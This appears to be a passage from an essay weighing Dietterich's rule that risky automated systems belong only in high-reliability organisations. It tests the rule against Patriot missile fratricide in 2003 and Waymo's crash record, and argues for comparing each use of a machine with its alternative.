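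By Hawley's account, Patriot units were not highly reliable, and they killed three allied airmen. But they also stopped every ballistic missile that threatened the areas they defended, at a time when commanders feared chemical warheads. After the second shooting, the Air Force required Patriot units to get permission before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of combat, because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask for permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after the change.

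Dietterich could reply to Waymo's record in two ways. First, the record comes from one company, with its own engineers, remote staff and regulators, so it does not show how the same cars would perform under a careless owner. Uber's test programme shows how much an owner can get wrong. Second, an average can hide rare failures that affect a whole fleet. A human driver's mistake usually affects one car, whereas a faulty software update could affect 3,000 at once. A fleet with 82 per cent fewer ordinary crashes could still lose its advantage if such a failure were severe enough.

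These replies support comparing a system with the alternative more than they support a ban. Dietterich states his rule in two forms. The weaker form forbids deployment where high reliability is impossible, and the stronger one, in his conclusion, permits it only in organisations that maintain high reliability. The objection is very damaging to the stronger form, which would rule out machines that save lives under merely competent management. It is less damaging to the weaker form, because an officer with no time to check an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten may well be more dangerous with it than without it. In that case, the comparison leads to the same answer as Dietterich's rule.

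The comparison can also give different results for different uses of the same machine. In November 2026, California kept Waymo's cars off freeways, where they had recently ignored closures and remote staff could do little to help, but left them on city streets, where the evidence in their favour is much stronger. The Army could have drawn a similar line in 2003 by allowing automatic fire at ballistic missiles but requiring a second source of identification before firing at a suspected anti-radiation missile. That might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track in that case was of a ballistic missile.
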